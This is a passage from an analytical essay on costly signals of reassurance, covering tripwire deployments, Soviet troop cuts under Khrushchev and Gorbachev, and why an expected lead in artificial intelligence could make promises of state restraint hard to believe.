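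A small rise in the chance of intervention may not be enough to deter an attack. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if it conquers a territory without outside intervention and loses 30 if the defender's ally intervenes. With a 20% chance of intervention, an attack is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. If a tripwire raises that chance to 23%, the attack is still worth 0.8. If the chance of intervention stays at 20% but a larger force cuts the attacker's chance of success without further intervention to 50%, the attack is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30, or −2, and the attacker is deterred. These values are illustrative, and a 3-point change in survey support may not change the chance that a president would intervene by 3 points.

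### Do states tie their hands at all?

*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) extends this criticism from tripwires to the whole theory of tied hands. Reiter argues that leaders fear getting trapped in the wrong war and usually accept some loss of credibility to keep a way out. When they tie their hands, they do so as little as possible. They prefer to bear costs before a challenge, because that leaves them free to decide how to respond when one comes.

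Reiter argues that Cold War presidents Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe to force later American intervention. Reiter also finds that the treaty behind every alliance formed after 1945 is worded loosely enough to let a member stay out of a war without clearly breaking it.

This conflicts with Fearon's advice that leaders should usually prefer tied hands to sunk costs, and it fits poorly with Altman and Quek's finding that clear-cut sunk-cost signals are rare. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a sunk cost. A government that sends an armoured division to an ally pays in advance, but it also gets a useful fighting force, so the deployment is not a pure sunk cost.

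Reiter's evidence about motives does not settle how deployments affect a rival. A president might send troops for training or to calm an ally and still find it hard to abandon them later. Commitments that tie a government's hands are rare, but they could still work. Reiter thinks states avoid some of them precisely because they could remove a government's choice, while doubting that the deaths of a small contingent would do so. A rival should be cautious about any deployment that appears binding, since the government that designed it probably wanted a way out.

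If alliance treaties leave members so many ways to avoid their obligations, Fuhrmann and Sechser's alliance effect also needs another explanation. A treaty may show that two countries already share important interests, or it may make joint military planning easier.

### Size, vulnerability and difficulty of withdrawal

Size is the best supported of the three properties as a signal that a state will fight, provided the force can change the course of the battle. Frederick and colleagues used statistical models to compare American deployments with later military disputes between states. They found the clearest evidence of deterrence for heavy ground forces, such as armoured units, near the country under threat. The effect seems to come largely from what such a force could do. In Ward and Musgrave's survey, a few thousand troops had the same small effect on public support as tens of thousands.

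The idea that a force's vulnerability makes it a credible signal has much weaker support. Frederick and colleagues found that light ground forces inside the threatened country were associated with more disputes short of war, though that result depended heavily on Japan. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg (2018) argue in *Rethinking Reassurance* that the United States could replace vulnerable ground troops with capable offshore forces and unmanned weapons and still convince allies that it would defend them. If they are right, allies care more about what a force can do than about how many of its members might die.

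The evidence is mixed on whether forces that are harder to withdraw deter better. Frederick and colleagues generally found less evidence of deterrence for more mobile forces. They suggest that mobile forces may represent a weaker long-term commitment, since a ship that arrives this week can leave the next, but also that their effects may be harder to measure. Heavy ground units have a better record, but they are both hard to move and strong in battle, so it is unclear which property matters. Fuhrmann and Sechser found that placing nuclear weapons abroad added no measurable deterrence, even though these deployments were also substantial commitments.

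Mobile forces appear more effective in a crisis. Frederick and colleagues found that about two-thirds of all crises escalated to major clashes or war, compared with just over a quarter of those in which the United States sent forces. However, there were only about two dozen such deployments, and the United States could usually send ground troops only where it already had bases. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2020) goes further, citing research that permanent deployments do little to deter aggression, while moving carriers, amphibious groups or substantial ground forces can be effective. Forces that a government can later recall may therefore still deter an adversary if they arrive while it is deciding whether to attack.

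When a state withdraws offensive forces to reassure a rival, the rival needs to know how hard it would be to bring them back and whether they are large enough to matter. The vulnerability of a state's forces is a poor guide to its intent, because an expansionist state may expose a small garrison to danger while keeping its main army ready to attack.

A large force near a border may show that a state will defend its ally, but it can also make an attack across that border easier. RAND's *Deterrence and Escalation in Competition with Russia* concludes that forward forces and activities can deter hostile acts or provoke them, depending partly on how close, continuous and capable they are. Frederick and colleagues' results suggest that a state could compromise by keeping heavy forces in the wider region but away from the front line. These forces can still reinforce an ally, and the time they would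 need to reach the border gives the rival some warning.

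## Which Soviet force reductions persuaded Washington

Between 1955 and 1960 the Soviet Union announced troop cuts totaling 3.34 million, but American leaders barely changed their view of its aims. In December 1988 it promised to cut only 500,000, and by the end of 1989 President George H. W. Bush was beginning to think that those aims had changed. The size of a troop cut therefore appears to be a poor guide to how much it will reassure a rival. The two episodes also differed in leaders, weapons and economic conditions, so comparing them can rule out some explanations but cannot prove one.

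### Khrushchev's troop cuts

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced four rounds of cuts. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) used archives to trace how American officials judged them.

| Announcement | Size of the cut | American response |
|---|---|---|
| August 1955 | 640,000 | Officials could not tell whether this was a new cut or a corrected figure |
| May 1956 | 1.2 million | President Eisenhower thought Moscow was copying American cuts |
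| January 1958 | 300,000, including 41,000 from East Germany and 17,000 from Hungary | The State Department suspected that some of these troops had only recently arrived |
| January 1960 | 1.2 million, including 250,000 officers | The CIA director accepted the figures, but American policy stayed the same |

American officials had good reason to doubt the early figures. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, pointed out in February 1956 that Moscow had never said in detail how large its forces were. Without that starting figure, Washington couldn't judge how much the Soviets were giving up. Khrushchev later gave the 1955 total as 5.763 million, but declassified Soviet documents put the authorised strength that year at 4.8 million. The army had been shrinking since Stalin's death in 1953, before Khrushchev announced any cuts.

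The forces that remained could still invade Western Europe. In early 1955 the American military estimated that the Soviet Union had 175 combat-ready divisions and could mobilise another 125 within 30 days. The army could also call back the trained soldiers it had sent home. In 1957 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called manpower "the most meaningless thing to talk about", arguing that a country with 2.5 million men under arms might have several million more ready to pick up weapons.

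Washington also thought that an aggressive Soviet Union would have made the same cuts. Under his New Look policy, Eisenhower was cutting the American army and relying more on nuclear weapons. American planners expected large formations to be vulnerable on a nuclear battlefield, so they thought smaller Soviet forces might fight better. A national intelligence estimate of May 1955, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, predicted that Soviet numbers would stay about the same while the forces became more effective. When the numbers fell, analysts still expected the forces to become more effective.

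Premier Nikolai Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower in May 1956 that the latest cut proved Soviet sincerity "better than any words". Eisenhower replied in August that he doubted such reductions would do much to remove fear. Dulles thought Moscow needed the money and the workers, and hoped to weaken support for rearmament in West Germany. That November, Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising, showing what the remaining army could do and that Khrushchev was willing to use it.

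The 1960 cut was harder to dismiss. CIA director Allen Dulles calculated that it would leave the Soviet Union with 2.423 million troops, fewer than an American disarmament study had recently recommended for the United States. He told the National Security Council that Khrushchev seemed to have ruled out general war as a deliberate policy. Over the next year, American intelligence agencies saw the number of Soviet divisions fall from 175 to about 140, at least half of them below full strength.

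But Khrushchev had also created a separate missile force a month before the announcement, and American attention moved to missiles. Intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles by 1961. At the time it had four in operation. Moscow had exaggerated its missile strength, so the troop cut looked like a smaller sacrifice than it would have if Washington had known the true number.

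Khrushchev had also demanded in 1958 that the Western powers leave West Berlin. In April 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates wrote that he saw "no fundamental change in the threat" to the city. In July 1961, less than eighteen months after announcing the troop cuts, Khrushchev suspended them and raised military spending during a new crisis over Berlin, so it would have been a mistake for Washington to treat the 1960 announcement as a lasting change.

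Bowen argues that Khrushchev sincerely wanted to reduce tension and overrode serious military opposition to do it. This may be right, but a ruler who planned to coerce the West with missiles could also have cut his infantry. American officials had spent years describing the Soviet army as the main threat to Europe, yet they gave Moscow little credit for shrinking it.

### The INF Treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan

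Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and offered that year to stop nuclear tests and missile deployments. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh 2007) reports Kydd's finding that these offers had little effect on American beliefs. Kydd credits four later Soviet acts with changing those beliefs: accepting American terms on intermediate-range missiles, leaving Afghanistan, cutting conventional forces and letting the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

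Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had proposed this "zero option" six years earlier, when the Soviet Union had many such missiles in place and the United States had not yet deployed its own in Europe. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from each side watched the other's work. Both countries could keep the nuclear warheads, but replacing the missiles and launchers would have taken years and been hard to hide.

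The treaty removed one means of attacking Western Europe but left the larger one, conventional forces, in place. In May 1988 the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had more than twice as many tanks as NATO and over three times as much artillery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*. Some Western critics thought the treaty had made matters worse, because NATO had relied on nuclear weapons to offset that advantage. On 1 December 1988, almost a year after the signing, an American intelligence estimate concluded that Gorbachev's reforms had not yet changed "the basic elements of Soviet defense policy and practice".

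Trust may have been a cause of the treaty as well as a result. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, argues that the two sides withdrew the missiles only because Reagan and Gorbachev had first come to trust each other. The inspections cast some doubt on this, since they protected each side if it had misjudged the other. But if Reagan already trusted Gorbachev by late 1987, the treaty can't fully explain Reagan's change of view.

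Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan in May 1988, and the last of roughly 100,000 crossed the border on 15 February 1989. Moscow was no longer fighting to keep a friendly government in power, although it went on supplying that government with weapons. It could have sent the troops back within weeks, but that would have meant restarting an unpopular war.

The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan was weaker evidence of peaceful aims than its prominence suggests. The Soviet Union had failed to win in nine years, and even an expansionist government may abandon a conquest that is going badly. The withdrawal did show that Gorbachev would accept a visible defeat, which made it less likely that he would fight to hold other places.

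### The speech of December 1988

By the summer of 1988, American officials were saying publicly which Soviet forces worried them most. *Of MiGs and Plowshares*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the tanks, motorised artillery and bridging equipment kept near the front were inconsistent with a defensive doctrine.

On 7 December Gorbachev offered to remove some of these forces. In the speech, published as *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)* (1988), he promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 within two years, without waiting for an agreement. The Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. It would also remove 50,000 troops, 5,000 tanks, and assault-landing and river-crossing units from those countries. The divisions that stayed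 would be reorganised to become "unambiguously defensive".

The total of 500,000 was the least informative number in the speech. It included 260,000 troops east of the Ural Mountains, and American analysts thought that 60,000 of these had probably just come home from Afghanistan. The other 240,000 were stationed between the Atlantic and the Urals. Gorbachev promised to cut only 50,000 troops in Eastern Europe, not the 240,000 that Bowen gives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, this was about 10% of the Soviet troops in the three countries, whereas the six divisions were more than 40% of the Soviet tank divisions stationed in Eastern Europe. The cut therefore fell much more heavily on the forces best suited to a surprise attack.

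Sceptics at the Heritage Foundation asked in *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* whether the Soviet army would destroy the withdrawn tanks, store them or station them further back. They calculated that the Warsaw Pact would still have twice as many tanks as NATO after the cuts. In the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), American intelligence agencies checked the Soviet promises against information up to 1 September 1989.

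| Forces | Soviet promise | American estimate of progress by 1 September 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks leaving Eastern Europe | 5,300 (raised from 5,000) | Up to 2,800 |
| Tank divisions leaving Eastern Europe | 6 | 3 |
| Assault-crossing units leaving Eastern Europe | No number in the speech | 2 |
| Air assault units leaving Eastern Europe | No number in the speech | 4 |
| Tanks cut between the Atlantic and the Urals | 10,000 | 1,600 |
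| Artillery cut in the same area | 8,500 | 1,400 |
| Combat aircraft cut in the same area | 800 | 530 |

The withdrawals from Eastern Europe were real and roughly on schedule, but easier to reverse than Soviet officials had implied. In January 1989 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev said the army would destroy all 5,000 tanks. By May the chief of the General Staff was reserving the right to keep equipment, and in July Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov acknowledged that some of the tanks were going to other Soviet units. The tanks leaving Eastern Europe were mostly T-64s, which replaced older models inside the Soviet Union. Most of the artillery, and apparently some equipment from the river-crossing battalions, stayed behind to strengthen the remaining divisions.

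American intelligence agencies concluded that the cuts would greatly reduce the Soviet ability to attack. The Soviet army in Eastern Europe would go from 30 divisions to 24 and lose half its tanks. It could still launch smaller attacks, but a deep offensive against NATO would require "a massive and lengthy mobilization". According to a more cautious American estimate from September 1989, the cuts left the Warsaw Pact able to attack but lengthened its preparations.

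### When American officials changed their minds

Reagan was persuaded before the Soviet Union made its largest concessions. At the Moscow summit in May 1988, he took back his description of the country as an "evil empire" and credited Gorbachev with the reforms there. This was six months before Gorbachev's United Nations speech, and Soviet forces in Europe were still almost as strong as when Reagan had used the phrase in 1983.

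The speech surprised the CIA. Douglas MacEachin, who ran its office of Soviet analysis, told a Senate committee the same day that anyone who had predicted a cut of 500,000 troops a week earlier "would have been told we were crazy". His office had struggled to get others to consider that Moscow might cut 50,000 or 60,000 on its own.

Bush, then president-elect, met Gorbachev in New York that day and said he would need time to review policy. The National Security Archive (2008), a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that his caution wasted at least a year when dramatic arms cuts were possible. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said in January 1989 that Gorbachev was probably trying to make trouble within NATO through a "peace offensive". The suspicion had some basis, because documents in a later collection from the National Security Archive (2018) show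 Italian officials complaining that a less frightening Soviet Union would make it harder to maintain defence spending, a result that a hostile Soviet leader would also have welcomed.

An April estimate accepted that Gorbachev was sincere about reform but questioned whether he could sustain it. In May, Bush said that Moscow had promised better relations before and then returned to militarism, so "promises are never enough". Under a presidential directive issued in September, the test was whether Moscow changed its forces and institutions in ways it could reverse only "at great cost, economically and politically". Moving T-64s to depots beyond the Urals was only a start toward meeting that test.

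The events of autumn 1989 came closer to meeting that standard. Gorbachev had told the United Nations that every nation's freedom to choose its own system was "a universal principle to which there should be no exceptions". In November 1989 East Germany opened the Berlin Wall, and communist governments were losing power across the region. The Soviet Union still had hundreds of thousands of troops nearby and kept them in their barracks. Soviet leaders facing a similar threat in 1956 had sent tanks into Hungary, so this time inaction was informative. It was also hard to undo, because once non-communist governments controlled the police, ministries and local armies, Moscow could have regained its position only by invading its own allies.

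Bush met Gorbachev again at Malta in early December. According to Bowen, Bush's view began to change at this meeting, and he left believing that Moscow was unlikely to use force against the democratic movements or German reunification. The Berlin Wall had been open for three weeks by then, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the conversation and how much from events.

### Costly signals, exposure and political risk

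The order of events broadly supports Kydd's model of costly signals in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. The 1985 proposals required little sacrifice from Moscow and achieved little. When Moscow accepted the fall of allied governments in 1989, it gave up its main gain from the Second World War, which impressed even Scowcroft and Bush. But the model does not explain why Reagan and Bush reacted so differently to the same INF Treaty and the same Afghan withdrawal.

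Kydd and Bowen reached different conclusions partly because they looked at different people, and both could be right about the people they studied. Kydd examined a wide sample of American opinion, including the president, other politicians, commentators and newspaper editorials, and found increasing trust across most of it. Bowen concentrated on a few senior officials and found that they remained suspicious through most of 1989.

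Walsh argues that models like Kydd's wrongly treat a country as a single decision maker. The United States responded warmly to Soviet political initiatives, for example by agreeing to reshape NATO in ways that would reassure Moscow, but it offered little economic aid. Bush wanted to give much less than the Democrats in Congress did. A reassuring signal can bring people's beliefs together without making them agree about who should pay. A sender that judges its success by the size of the rival's concessions may therefore underestimate how much trust it has gained.

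Montgomery argues that a gesture must expose the state making it to danger if it is to persuade. This explains Khrushchev's failure better than Gorbachev's success. Khrushchev's cuts exposed the Soviet Union to little danger because it kept a huge army and a growing nuclear arsenal. Gorbachev gave up much more and left the Soviet Union far less able to dominate its neighbours, but thousands of nuclear warheads still protected its territory from invasion. Nuclear weapons had made Khrushchev's infantry look dispensable, but they could not keep Prague or Budapest under Soviet control. Giving up the forces that could was therefore evidence of Gorbachev's intentions, even though the Soviet Union remained protected by its nuclear weapons.

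Bowen argues instead that officials believe a rival's signal when its leader puts his own political survival at risk, usually by defying the army or other powerful groups at home. In 1956 Americans dismissed the cuts because they thought relieving the economy would make Khrushchev politically safer. In 1960 and 1988 they saw a leader defying his own generals and recognised the cuts as attempts at reassurance. A leader who expected to attack soon would have good reason not to antagonise the officers who would have to fight.

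The theory deals more with whether officials recognise a signal than with whether it persuades them. Bowen counts a case as a "correct assessment" if American officials understood what the Soviet leader meant to convey. By that standard they were right in 1960 and 1988, but neither troop cut by itself changed their view of Soviet intentions. Bowen also finds that a leader can take too much political risk. In 1989 American officials worried that Gorbachev had angered so many people that hardliners would remove him and reverse his policies. A risk large enough to prove a leader's sincerity may therefore make his promises less likely to last.

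Only three of the nine Soviet signals Bowen examined were troop reductions, so many other explanations are possible. The 1988 cut, for instance, came after three years of better relations, and the 1956 cut came before the invasion of Hungary. Officials might have judged the two cuts differently even if both leaders had faced the same opposition at home.

Soviet domestic reforms may also have built trust before Gorbachev could safely make large military concessions. From 1985 to 1987 he released dissidents from internal exile, made it easier for Jews to emigrate and allowed more open criticism of the government. These reforms would not have made the Soviet Union easier to attack, even if the United States had given nothing in return. A peaceful state can therefore begin with reform at home even when it distrusts its rival too much to withdraw troops.

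Domestic reform is evidence of peaceful intent only if governments that want reform also tend to want peace abroad. Americans plausibly believed this about a Soviet leader who loosened censorship, and Bowen reports that the reforms strengthened Reagan's good opinion of Gorbachev. But a government can modernise at home to compete better abroad, and the reforms did not reduce the number of tanks in East Germany. They probably helped most by making later military concessions easier to believe.

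### Did the Soviet Union cut its forces because it was poor?

The most serious objection to treating Gorbachev's concessions as evidence of peaceful aims is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford its forces. If so, an expansionist leader might have made the same cuts and planned to rebuild the army once the economy recovered. The National Intelligence Council called Gorbachev's economic agenda "an overriding consideration" in its assessment of the withdrawals. Dulles had said much the same about Khrushchev.

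Economic need reduces what a rival can learn from force cuts, but it affects some cuts more than others. Suppose a rival puts the probability that a poor state is security-seeking at 0.4. If nine in ten poor states of either kind would reduce their total manpower, a manpower cut leaves the estimate at 0.4. But suppose 60% of the security-seeking states would also withdraw their forward tanks and bridging units, while only 20% of the expansionist states would, because the rest would save money elsewhere. Withdrawing those forces would then raise the estimate to 0.67. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a rival should look at what a poor state cuts first.

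Khrushchev saved money mainly on soldiers and surface ships while investing in missiles. Gorbachev also wanted savings, but he accepted deep cuts in the units that threatened Western Europe most. An aggressor short of money could have disbanded units in Siberia or Central Asia and kept all its tank divisions in East Germany.

The poverty argument also does not easily explain the timing. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist whom Bowen cites, found that neither labour shortages under Khrushchev nor economic pressure under Gorbachev forced the Soviet Union to make unilateral cuts. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) quotes the scholar David Shumaker's observation that earlier Soviet leaders had responded to similar pressures in fundamentally different ways. A weak economy gave Gorbachev a reason to seek better relations with the West but did not determine what he would concede.

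Forsberg compares two disputes that Gorbachev faced at the same time. Gorbachev accepted a united Germany within NATO but refused to return the Kurile Islands to Japan, although Japan offered economic help in exchange. Germany mattered far more to Soviet security, and the Soviet Union was equally poor during both negotiations. Forsberg attributes the difference largely to trust, which had grown between Soviet and German leaders but was missing with Japan.

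The comparison between East Germany and the Kuriles shows that poverty alone can't explain what Gorbachev gave up, but it is weaker evidence for trust. He may have conceded East Germany because he was already losing it. By 1990 it was collapsing, and keeping it would have required force against a large population, whereas keeping the Kuriles required almost nothing.

The United States also had to consider that Gorbachev, or a successor, might want only what some American analysts called a "breathing space" in the April 1989 estimate, and would return to competition once the Soviet economy recovered. Destroyed missiles and independent governments in Eastern Europe offered much more protection against this possibility than tanks in storage did, whatever Gorbachev's motives had been.

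### What leaders and intelligence services noticed

The differences between Reagan, Bush and the intelligence agencies fit Yarhi-Milo's finding on selective attention. She argues that leaders rely heavily on personal impressions, while intelligence services concentrate on what they are organised to measure, especially an adversary's military capabilities.

According to Bowen's summary of her research, nobody in Washington in the mid-1980s believed that Soviet intentions were benign. Reagan's view began to soften in 1986 but did not change substantially until 1987, after he had met Gorbachev several times. In the December 1988 estimate, analysts still found no basic change in Soviet defence policy because the forces they counted had hardly changed. They counted the tanks once the withdrawal began, and by October 1989 they judged it to be real.

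Bush had been vice-president throughout Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev, but they left him warier than Reagan. He and Scowcroft feared that Gorbachev's charm had misled Reagan. A warm relationship that reassures one president may therefore make the next one more suspicious, especially if he thinks his predecessor was naive.

Neither way of judging was clearly better. Reagan recognised a real change early, but personal impressions have misled other leaders. Neville Chamberlain, one of the leaders in Yarhi-Milo's study, came home from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing he could rely on Hitler's word. Analysts who count tanks are less likely to be misled by personal charm, but they may miss a change in policy until it affects the army. A government that wants to reassure a rival therefore has to give both leaders and analysts evidence they will notice.

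### How certain does a rival need to be?

Rosato argues that great powers can rarely be confident that another great power means them no harm. Almost any act is consistent with more than one aim, and even a state with peaceful aims today may change them. The American record in 1989 is strong evidence for this view. After the INF Treaty, the retreat from Afghanistan and the largest Soviet troop cuts in almost thirty years, experienced officials still thought Gorbachev might be buying time.

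Glaser replies that states do not need that much confidence. A government has to compare the danger of trusting a hostile rival with the danger of provoking a peaceful one, and a modest change in its estimate of the rival's intent can alter which danger is greater. Kydd's model leads to the same conclusion. Its threshold for cooperating was one half, so if a security-seeking state's confidence that its rival is peaceful rises from 0.4 to 0.67, its best policy can change, even though a one-in-three chance of being exploited remains.

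The United States behaved roughly as Glaser and Kydd would expect. In 1989 it kept NATO and its nuclear weapons, but it negotiated further cuts in conventional forces and stopped treating every Soviet proposal as a trick. Rosato could reply that the United States took few risks, because the Soviet Union was giving up more than it asked for in return. Washington could therefore have cooperated without having learned much about Soviet intentions.

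Rosato's point about future intentions is harder to answer. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including Yazov, the defence minister who had overseen the withdrawals, put Gorbachev under house arrest and tried to take power. The coup collapsed within three days. If it had succeeded, correct judgments about Gorbachev's character would have been of little use. But the last Soviet troops had left Hungary and Czechoslovakia that June, and the missiles covered by the INF Treaty were gone. The new leaders would have inherited a large army in eastern Germany, but no allied government between it and the Soviet border would have been willing to help it attack.

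## Why an expected lead in AI weakens most signals

Gorbachev made his concessions while the Soviet Union was losing power, and some American officials still suspected a trick. A state that makes similar concessions while gaining power is harder to trust, because it may soon be strong enough to take back whatever it gave up. If rivals expect a country to pull far ahead in artificial intelligence, they may discount almost anything it does beforehand to reassure them.

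### Why rising states behave well

Whatever its aims, a rising state has reason to behave well while others can still contain it, as the example of China in the early 2000s showed. Yoder adds that a declining state is easier to judge, because its neighbours have probably seen how it behaved at the height of its power.

Kydd's two-round game shows how easily an expected growth in power can spoil a signal. If prior trust is 1/3, the stakes are equal in both rounds, and exploiting a trusting partner in the second round is worth 1, an expansionist state gives up 1/3 by cooperating in the first round and can expect to gain only 2/9 from being believed. It therefore does not copy a security-seeking state. If it expects to be stronger by the second round, so that exploitation would be worth 2, the expected gain rises to 5/9 and copying becomes worthwhile. A larger gesture would restore the difference,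 but at this level of trust a security-seeking state will not make one more than twice as large (α above 2). If exploitation would be worth more than 7/3, an expansionist state will copy even a gesture of that size, so no gesture can distinguish the two.

The rival can learn more by hedging, which means adopting limited containment short of war. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, finds this in a formal model of a declining state facing a rising one. When the declining state hedges, an expansionist state gains less by pretending to be harmless. In the example, hedging that cut the value of later exploitation from 2 to 1.3 would lower the expected gain to 0.32, just under the sacrifice of 1/3, so copying a harmless state would no longer be worthwhile. In Yoder's model, the rising state's cooperation then becomes informative enough to avert *preventive war*, which a state starts because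 it expects to be in a worse position later. This holds even when power shifts a great deal, although states with compatible aims still compete to some extent. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, similarly argue that limited conflict can forestall a larger one and help potential adversaries build trust.

A declining state can also give a rising one more freedom and watch what it does. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, shows that withdrawing from a region can tempt a hostile rising state to overturn the order there, so continued cooperation becomes better evidence of peaceful aims. A declining state may even benefit for a while from not knowing the rising state's aims. Haynes (2019), in *Useful ignorance*, points out that a rising state has to cooperate to look peaceful, and the declining state gains from that cooperation whatever the motive.

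These remedies suit a gradual power shift better than a sudden one. A declining state that withdraws from a region needs time to see how its rival responds and act on it. If AI made exploitation worth 20 instead of 2, limited containment would have to remove nearly all of that gain to make a gesture informative. A short timetable may also hinder peaceful states. In *A Question of Costliness*, Haynes finds that shorter time horizons can lead states to hedge under some conditions, which makes it harder for a benign state to signal its intentions.

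Haynes and Yoder describe a more hopeful case in *Offsetting Uncertainty*. A state that does not know which actions its rival would regard as cooperative has little to gain from pretending, so it may as well pursue its real goals. This could help two governments learn about each other's views on, for example, international rules for trade in AI services. It helps less with the fear of conquest, because every government knows that its rival would rather not be conquered.

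### Power helps threats and hurts promises

Coercion requires both a threat and a promise to leave the target alone if it complies. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, argues that power makes the threat more credible but the promise less so, because a state strong enough to carry out its threat can also more easily punish a target that complies, or come back with further demands.

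The researchers tested this on a nationally representative sample of Americans, who considered a hypothetical dispute in which China made demands of the United States. They varied China's relative power and its record of restraint. Greater power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made its assurances more credible. Participants were more likely to accept China's demands when both the threat and the assurance were credible.

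Tariq Aziz, an Iraqi minister, made a similar complaint about weapons inspections after the first Gulf War, saying that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack whether or not it complied. In 2003, the United States did assure the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi that it would not press for his removal, and he then dismantled his nuclear program. In 2011, under a different president, the United States intervened militarily against his government.

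The experiment measured how ordinary citizens reacted, and officials may judge a rival differently. It also concerned a single dispute, whereas a country with a large lead in AI would have to reassure its rivals about everything it might later demand. That country would also have earned its reputation for restraint when it was much weaker.

### When the lead might be decisive

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme version of this problem. They ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks gave it a *decisive strategic advantage*. A state with this advantage could get its way through every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. Rivals might fear for their survival and attack before the United States gained the advantage.

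American companies, not the government, are building these systems, but rivals may see little difference between the two. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

The *power-shift problem* is that a signal sent under today's balance of power has to remain convincing under a very different one. A state may show restraint now because others can punish it, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do if they no longer could. A penalty that looks large today may also seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer.

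The *type-shift problem* is that the state's aims may change, either because new leaders take over or because leaders who sincerely want restraint change their minds when domination becomes easy. Rivals have little precedent for judging this risk, because no government has ever held that much power.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signalling models to test which costs could make a promise of restraint credible. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage and chooses how large a signal to send. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If B does not attack, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it against B.

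Suppose each side would lose 10 from the war, and B would lose 100 if A dominated it. Using the advantage is worth 50 to an expansionist A and nothing to a security-seeking one. These numbers are invented, but the conclusions follow from the general model.

A security-seeking A would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An expansionist A would accept up to 60, because peace would save it 10 and let it gain 50. An expansionist state will therefore accept any sunk cost that a peaceful state would. As with other costly gestures of reassurance, the state that its rival fears has more to gain from being believed.

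Installment costs fail for the same reason. Only tied-hands costs, which A avoids by keeping its promise, and reducible costs, which A recovers by keeping it, can change A's decision.

| Cost attached to A's promise | Payoff to an expansionist A if it uses its advantage | Payoff if it holds back | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk or installment cost of 8 | 42 | −8 | Uses it |
| Tied-hands or reducible cost of 8 | 42 | 0 | Uses it |
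| Tied-hands or reducible cost of 40 | 10 | 0 | Uses it |
| Tied-hands or reducible cost of 60 | −10 | 0 | Holds back |

The penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 50 in this example. Both kinds of state then make the promise and keep it. B learns nothing about A's aims, because both kinds act the same way (they "pool"), but it no longer needs to know them. The penalty works by changing what an expansionist A will do, much as Schelling's burned bridge changes what an army will do.

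Patell and Guest find one exception, in which the two kinds of state act differently. Suppose an expansionist A fears that B will catch up and become dangerous if A leaves its advantage unused. If A considers this at least as bad as a preventive war, and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 60, A will refuse to make the promise. B can then tell which kind of state A is. This case is narrow because it requires a state that would accept a war now rather than hold a lead it could not use. It also ends in war whenever A is expansionist.

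It is hard to think of a real tied-hands cost that approaches the value of world domination. Patell and Guest, like Yoder, doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, although they cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. Other governments can normally retaliate against a state that breaks its word, but they might be unable to if that state had a decisive advantage. The United States would still lose something by ruling through fear instead of growing rich alongside willing partners, but Patell and Guest think this loss is probably too small to make its promise credible by itself.

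Reducible costs look more promising because they need not depend on anyone's disapproval. A could hand over valuable assets and get them back only if it behaved. But the assets would have to be worth 50 to A when it was tempted, and these may be much harder to find than assets worth 50 today. If AI made A so rich that a deposit of 60 was later worth only 12 to it, an expansionist A would abandon the deposit and take the prize. In the model, A also loses its deposit if B attacks anyway, so a peaceful A that misjudged B would lose 70 instead of 10.

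### When the promise outlives the leaders

A security-seeking government may not stay in power long enough to keep its promise. Suppose B is sure that A's present leaders are peaceful but sees some chance, *p*, that A will become expansionist before it gains its advantage. If an expansionist A would use that advantage to dominate B, B's expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, while its loss from war is a certain 10. B will wait only if *p* is 10% or less. In general, B will wait only if *p* is no larger than its loss from war divided by its loss from domination.

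Patell and Guest present this as a way a tied-hands promise can fail, but it fails only if the penalty is too small to stop the new leaders. A penalty of 60 would restrain a government that valued domination at 50, however recently it had come to want it, but not one that valued domination at 80. A state that wants its promise to survive a change of government therefore needs a penalty well above the one that would restrain its present leaders. That makes the power-shift problem worse, because the value of the penalty may be falling as the temptation grows.

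### Making domination impossible in advance

If no penalty is large enough, a state could try to remove its own option to dominate others. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. The United States might ensure that its AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for domination, such as designing radically new weapons or running devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build systems that had those capabilities but refused to use them for domination, even when their operators asked. If rivals were certain the guarantee would hold, they would not have to worry about American aims or the next president.

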